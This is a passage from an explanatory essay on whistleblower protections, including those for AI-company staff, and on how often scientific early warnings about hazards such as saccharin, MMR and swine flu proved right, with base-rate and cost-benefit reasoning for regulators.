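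Whistleblowers can sometimes earn money under American law too. The Securities and Exchange Commission can give them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases where these exceed $1 million, but only when a company has broken securities law.

### Lawful products fall through the gap

American federal staff may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without identifying a broken law. No general federal law gives company employees the same right. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes how Congress has protected workers one sector at a time, such as those in nuclear energy and airlines. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegality.

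Staff of publicly traded companies have some protection if they report securities fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This helps explain why Haugen took Facebook's documents to the SEC. The claim that Instagram harmed girls alleged a financial offence only when combined with the claim that Facebook had misled investors about the harm.

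The difference would matter for the hypothetical petrol additive that damages rats' nerves but has no known human victims. British law would probably protect a chemist at the maker who told a health regulator about the danger. In most American states, the chemist would first have to find a legal breach, such as a failure to hand over legally required test results. Like Henderson and Patterson, a university toxicologist who published the same warning would not be an oil company's employee, and so would have little protection in either country if the company then cancelled a research contract.

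### Staff of AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

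California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects people who warn of some lawful dangers, but only catastrophic ones. Under *Labor Code section 1107*, the danger must risk death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A slow harm like that of leaded petrol would not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protection, which mainly covers staff who manage safety risks.

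The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the failure broke no law. They could report it to supervisors, regulators or Congress, but the bill does not mention the press. It was still pending in September 2026, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. Senators had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

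Since August 2026, European Union law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection does not cover reports of dangers that are lawful. However, the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach.

### Do these laws work?

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist and former president of Whistleblowers Australia, thinks whistleblower protections usually fail. In *Don't blow the whistle!*, Martin (2025) argues that employers rarely admit they are punishing someone for a disclosure. Instead, they find fault with the employee's work or abolish the whole department. If the employee sues, the employer may offer a settlement that requires silence. Even if the employee wins, the original hazard may remain.

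Martin gives the example of Richard Boyle, who reported harsh debt collection at the Australian Tax Office. Boyle complained internally, then to an official watchdog, and finally to the media. In 2023 a judge ruled that the law protected his disclosure but not how he had collected the evidence beforehand. An insider who copies company files could face the same problem.

Martin also cites William De Maria's research, in which whistleblowers said fewer than one in ten of their approaches to official agencies had helped. Martin thinks employees should learn to gather evidence, find allies and, where possible, leak the evidence anonymously. In his experience, change usually comes from publicity, whereas reporting to a manager first gives wrongdoers time to destroy evidence.

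He admits that his organisation mostly hears from people whose complaints have gone badly. A survey that did not rely on such people found less retaliation. A. J. Brown's team contacted staff at 118 public agencies for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), and 7,663 of them, about a third, responded. About 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. But this figure covers all kinds of reports, and Martin is mainly concerned with serious ones that involve senior managers, which tend to bring harsher reprisals.

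Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, agrees that the odds are poor. He reports in *Lessons Learned from 45 Years Working with Whistleblowers* that only about 20 per cent of whistleblowers worldwide win when a court or tribunal decides their case on its merits. The figure excludes settlements and does not show how many of those who lost had a good case.

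Devine and Alicia Reaves warn that whistleblowers who have only legal rights are "in serious trouble". They defend the law because it can bring in more powerful allies. Joseph Settepani, an FDA scientist, objected that the agency tolerated unapproved drugs in animal feed, partly because they could spread antibiotic resistance. The FDA moved him from its headquarters to a trailer in the countryside. He used the Office of Special Counsel's disclosure channel and testified to Congress, and a congressional report supported him. The FDA then approved national testing of milk for animal drugs. In Wigand's case, a subpoena from state prosecutors overrode his confidentiality agreement.

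Devine and Reaves chose people whose disclosures had made a difference, so their examples are biased in the opposite direction from Martin's. Both sides think the law is weak on its own, but Devine and Reaves would still use it as part of a public campaign.

Martin's alternative suits an employee with an incriminating memo better than it suits a scientist giving an early warning. Other researchers need to check the scientist's methods and get answers to their objections, which is difficult if the scientist is anonymous. Rowland and Molina, for example, had to defend their calculation in public for years.

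Devine writes that people most often keep quiet because they think speaking up will change nothing, with fear the second most common reason. He therefore wants the law to give whistleblowers progress reports and a chance to rebut an organisation's denials. Protection from dismissal would not persuade someone who expected the warning to be ignored.

### Help from other scientists

Gee thinks scientists who give early warnings need support from their colleagues more than they need new laws. He wants professional societies to promise to defend members who warn in good faith and on reasonable evidence, even if they later prove wrong. He accepts that this would protect some scientists who raise false alarms. Those who judge a warning should have no stake in the science it challenges. Gee cites a World Trade Organization ruling that experts who had helped write a scientific report could not impartially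 assess criticism of it.

Gee also proposed a European award for harassed early-warning scientists, named after Henrik Ibsen, whose play *An Enemy of the People* is about a doctor who faces public anger for reporting a health hazard. He wanted these scientists to be recognized promptly, because vindication often comes too late to help them. But requiring winners to have suffered harassment would exclude equally good scientists whose employers had treated them well.

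More practical help already exists. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has offered climate scientists free legal aid since 2011. Perrigo writes in *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers* that the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, gave Haugen legal advice and psychological support and has found temporary safe houses for others.

In 2024 a group of researchers published a guide for scientists facing intimidation. One of them, Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, said that universities had the main responsibility because they encourage the public-interest research that puts their staff at risk. But Lauren Kurtz, who runs the climate fund, said in *Harassed?* (Tollefson, 2024) that institutions often protect themselves first and frequently refuse to give their researchers a lawyer.

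## How often early warnings were wrong, and how to tell

David Gee wanted scientists to defend colleagues who gave early warnings. Some of those colleagues would turn out to be wrong, but we cannot tell how many from the five products.

### What a list of vindicated critics leaves out

Suppose 100 scientists publish early warnings on similar evidence, and 20 of them are right. Historians later write about 15 of those 20, because the harm was large, but about only one of the 80 who were wrong. In these histories, 15 of the 16 critics, or 94 per cent, were right, but the next critic with similar evidence still has a 20 per cent chance of being right.

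More generally, let *p* be the proportion of warnings that are right, and suppose that historians record a proportion *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones. The proportion of right warnings in the history books is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This figure can be close to 100 per cent even when *p* is small, if *b* is much smaller than *a*. Opponents of regulation have compiled their own lists of scares that came to nothing, and these have the opposite bias. To estimate *p*, a researcher would have to choose warnings without regard to how they turned out and check each one.

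### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

While preparing its first collection of case histories, the European Environment Agency asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that it considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more thoroughly, looking through the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive, most of them in four works.

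The researchers accepted a case only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" (defined as 67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they used international scientific reviews if there were any, then national reviews, then journal articles.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner list the verdict on every case. The table gives the totals.

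| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

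The researchers started from alleged false alarms rather than from warnings in general, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of early warnings. The largest group, 32 hazards, was undecided. If all of them proved imaginary, the number of false positives could rise to 36.

Since then, opinion on some undecided cases has moved in opposite directions. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. But in December 2024 the European Union adopted a ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food. Bisphenol A is the chemical behind a "baby bottle scare" on the list.

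The standard of proof also helped keep the number of false positives low. It is hard to show that something is harmless, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had by then classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. In effect, the review put the burden of proof on anyone who said an alarm was false.

### Cox's criticism

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count mistakes but thought the researchers had been too quick to call a risk "real". He said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, a toxic contaminant, he said they had counted the assumption that children swallow polluted soil as evidence of a real danger. He argued that researchers using such criteria could label even a non-existent risk as real, which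 might explain why they had found so few false positives.

The review also had no category for warnings that were right about a hazard but exaggerated it. For example, sceptics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. The researchers classified it as a real risk because a 1996 federal assessment had found damage to some sensitive mountain forests, although the same assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected.

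The researchers published a reply in the same issue of the journal. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify some cases differently, and say they set out their method so that the analysis could be repeated. They remain confident that genuine false positives are rare in the literature, and conclude that they are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their study cannot establish that comparison, because they did not count both kinds of mistake in the same set of warnings.

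### The four cases they accepted

Only two of the four false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, concerned a suspect product. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. In 1968 the United States withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had shown ill effects, including fewer surviving young. A World Health Organization review found in 1981 that irradiated food was safe at the doses it had examined, and American regulators began approving more uses. Many shoppers still avoided irradiated food. The verdict covers only the safety of consumers, not that of workers at irradiation plants.

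The other two false positives were forecasts of disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The swine flu programme of 1976 did the most direct harm. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

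One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this. The head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break, because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to worry. In the 1957 epidemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the large outbreaks began. But British researchers then gave the new virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

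About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the CDC stopped the programme. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, was appearing in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates the vaccine would have caused roughly 160 to 400 extra cases. The epidemic never came. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

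### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to measuring how often warnings are right. He took 31 health warnings from a collection that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless chose them because they caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971, whether or not they later proved true. They included warnings about fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT and birth control pills. Mazur judged each one by what scientists had learned in the about 30 years since. He acknowledged that experts could still disagree and that some readers would see any verdict as political.

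He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of his book's publisher. That makes 58 per cent valid, but even if the 31 had been a random sample of such controversies, the true figure could easily lie between about 41 and 74 per cent. The collection also leaves out warnings that never attracted public attention.

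The verdicts depend on the standard of proof here too. In 1959 American officials warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. *Resources* calls the warning a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

Mazur then looked for features that people could have noticed at the start. The best sign of whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was true, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were right about as often as the rest.

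These signs would have favoured Rowland and Molina, who worked at a university and published in *Nature*. They would have counted against Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist, soon after the cranberry scare and the discovery that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Yet she was right that DDT harmed wildlife. Mazur's signs are based on only 31 cases, so they can shift the odds but cannot replace examining the evidence.

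### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after a sound Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. A 1958 law forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals, even if only at high doses. Saccharin was then the only sugar substitute on the American market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

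Later reviews found that tumours appeared in rats only when saccharin made up at least 1 to 3 per cent of their diet. *Safety and efficacy of sodium saccharin when used as a feed flavour* equates 1 per cent of the diet with 500 milligrams a day for each kilogram of the rat's weight. The same dose for a 70-kilogram adult would be 35 grams of pure saccharin a day, 100 times the limit that international experts now accept.

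Researchers need high doses to detect a small risk in a few hundred rats, so a high dose does not make an animal experiment useless. Studies of how the tumours formed gave a better reason to discount the result. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners* describes the proposed mechanism, in which sodium saccharin binds to proteins in rats' urine and helps form tiny crystals that scrape the lining of the bladder. As the lining repeatedly repairs itself, tumours become more likely. The effect occurred only in rats, and only if their exposure included the first month of life. In 1999 IARC concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to people and removed saccharin from its list of possible human carcinogens.

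Studies of people supported the same conclusion. In 1980 American researchers compared about 3,000 bladder cancer patients with about 5,800 other people and found no higher risk overall among those who used artificial sweeteners. The joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization halved its recommended limit for saccharin in 1977 as a precaution. It later restored the original limit, according to *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*.

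The American label lasted 23 years. It worried people needlessly and may have led some to return to sugar, but they could still buy saccharin. Canada banned it from processed food until 2014. Hansen and Tickner argue that the label was reasonable in 1977, because nobody could have known that rats were the exception. They also point out that cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, so the alarm may have encouraged competition.

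### MMR and autism

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 co-authors published a study of 12 children in the *Lancet*. The children had bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases the parents or a doctor linked the first symptoms to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The researchers wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines until the question was settled.

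The study had no comparison group, and coincidence could easily explain the timing, because parents often notice autism in the second year, soon after the vaccination. Suppose 600,000 children receive the vaccine in a year, one in 200 is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at a random time in the 12 months after the injection. About 115 families would notice them within two weeks even if the vaccine had no effect.

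Researchers could test the claim by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. A Danish study in 2002 followed more than 537,000 children, including about 97,000 who had not received MMR, and found no higher risk of autism in the vaccinated group. Other large studies found the same. Hansen and Tickner note that a few small studies had supported Wakefield, but expert reviews found serious flaws in their design.

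By then many parents had lost confidence. The share of English children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92 per cent in 1995–96 to 80 per cent in 2003–04. Preventing measles outbreaks requires protecting about 95 per cent of children. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced about 1,200 reported cases and killed one man. Many of those who fell ill were the right age to have missed the vaccine during the scare.

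No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, so the 88-case review could not count the scare over it as a regulatory false positive. Yet the scare probably did more harm than the saccharin label. A review that counts only government action leaves out the harm done when frightened people avoid a product on their own.

### Wakefield's punishment

In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money from lawyers who were preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. Ten of the 12 co-authors then withdrew the paper's suggestion of a link. In January 2010 a panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval. The *Lancet* retracted the whole paper a few days later, and in May the council struck Wakefield off the medical register.

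Wakefield's claim was wrong, although he lost more than Clair Patterson or Herbert Needleman did. His supporters saw him as a brave scientist whom the establishment had silenced. Punishment is evidence for a warning only if it happens more often to critics who are right than to those who are wrong, and nobody has shown that it does. Institutions may punish critics for misconduct as well as for exposing a danger.

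Punishment does not show that a warning is false either. The panel said it was not deciding whether MMR caused autism. It also struck off John Walker-Smith, the senior doctor on the study, but in 2012 a High Court judge overturned that decision because the panel's reasoning was inadequate. The ruling cleared Walker-Smith but did not change the evidence about the vaccine.

### Why a second, different test matters

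Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chemicals are dangerous, and that a laboratory test detects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous chemicals and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If the laboratory then gives the flagged chemicals a second, equally good test, it will flag about 8 dangerous chemicals and 2 or 3 harmless ones again, so about 77 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct.

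This improvement depends on the two tests being prone to different errors. More rat studies of saccharin would have kept finding tumours, because the error came from relying on rats, but studies of people and of the mechanism could reveal it. Likewise, another dozen families who remembered autism starting after MMR would have added very little evidence, while the Danish comparison added a great deal. The warning about CFCs passed several different tests, from the balloon measurements to the detection of chlorine monoxide, before anyone found the ozone hole.

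### How likely must the harm be?

A regulator often has to decide before those tests are complete. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* points out that treating a claim as true for the purpose of a decision is different from believing it, and that the decision depends on the consequences. A simple rule is to restrict a product when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that it is harmful, *L* is the loss that the restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. If the loss is 10 and the cost is 1, in the same units, the regulator should act when the probability is above 1/10, or 10 per cent. Nine out of ten such restrictions could then turn out to be unnecessary without making the policy a bad one.

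| Situation | Loss prevented | Cost of restriction | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Cheap substitute available | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Users also lose benefits worth 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Substitute would do harm worth 4 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Acting on a warning requires less evidence when there is a cheap substitute, such as pump sprays for CFC aerosols, because little is lost if the warning is wrong. Alcohol blends might also have replaced leaded petrol, though at a higher price. But a substitute may have risks of its own. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krauss and Tickner, 2008) argues that this is a reason to compare the options carefully, not to abandon precaution. The main harm from withdrawing the MMR vaccine would have been more measles, so a precautionary ban would have needed much stronger evidence than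 a study of 12 children could provide.

Waiting for more evidence can be better than either restricting a product now or allowing it permanently. Suppose a product has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10, and restricting it costs 1, which nobody can recover because factories must replace their equipment. Allowing it permanently has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so restricting it now is the better of the two. But suppose a one-year study would show whether the product is harmful, and a tenth of the loss would occur during that year. If the product is harmful, waiting costs 1 in damage and 1 for the restriction. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than half the cost of restricting it now.

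Long-lasting harm changes the answer. Suppose a year of further exposure made half of the loss unavoidable, as could happen with a pollutant that stays in the air for decades. The expected cost of waiting would then be 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 1.2, and the regulator should restrict the product now. *Using Risk Assessment, Benefit‐Cost Analysis, and Real Options* applies this kind of reasoning to the precautionary principle, with methods that account for irreversible choices.

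When a restriction is easy to lift, there is also less reason to wait for a study before imposing it, because the regulator can remove it if the product proves safe. In 1976 the American government could have made the swine flu vaccine and stored it, which would have kept most of its options open but risked a slower start to vaccination. But waiting only helps if somebody does the study, and the government did not do one after the lead committee's 1926 report.
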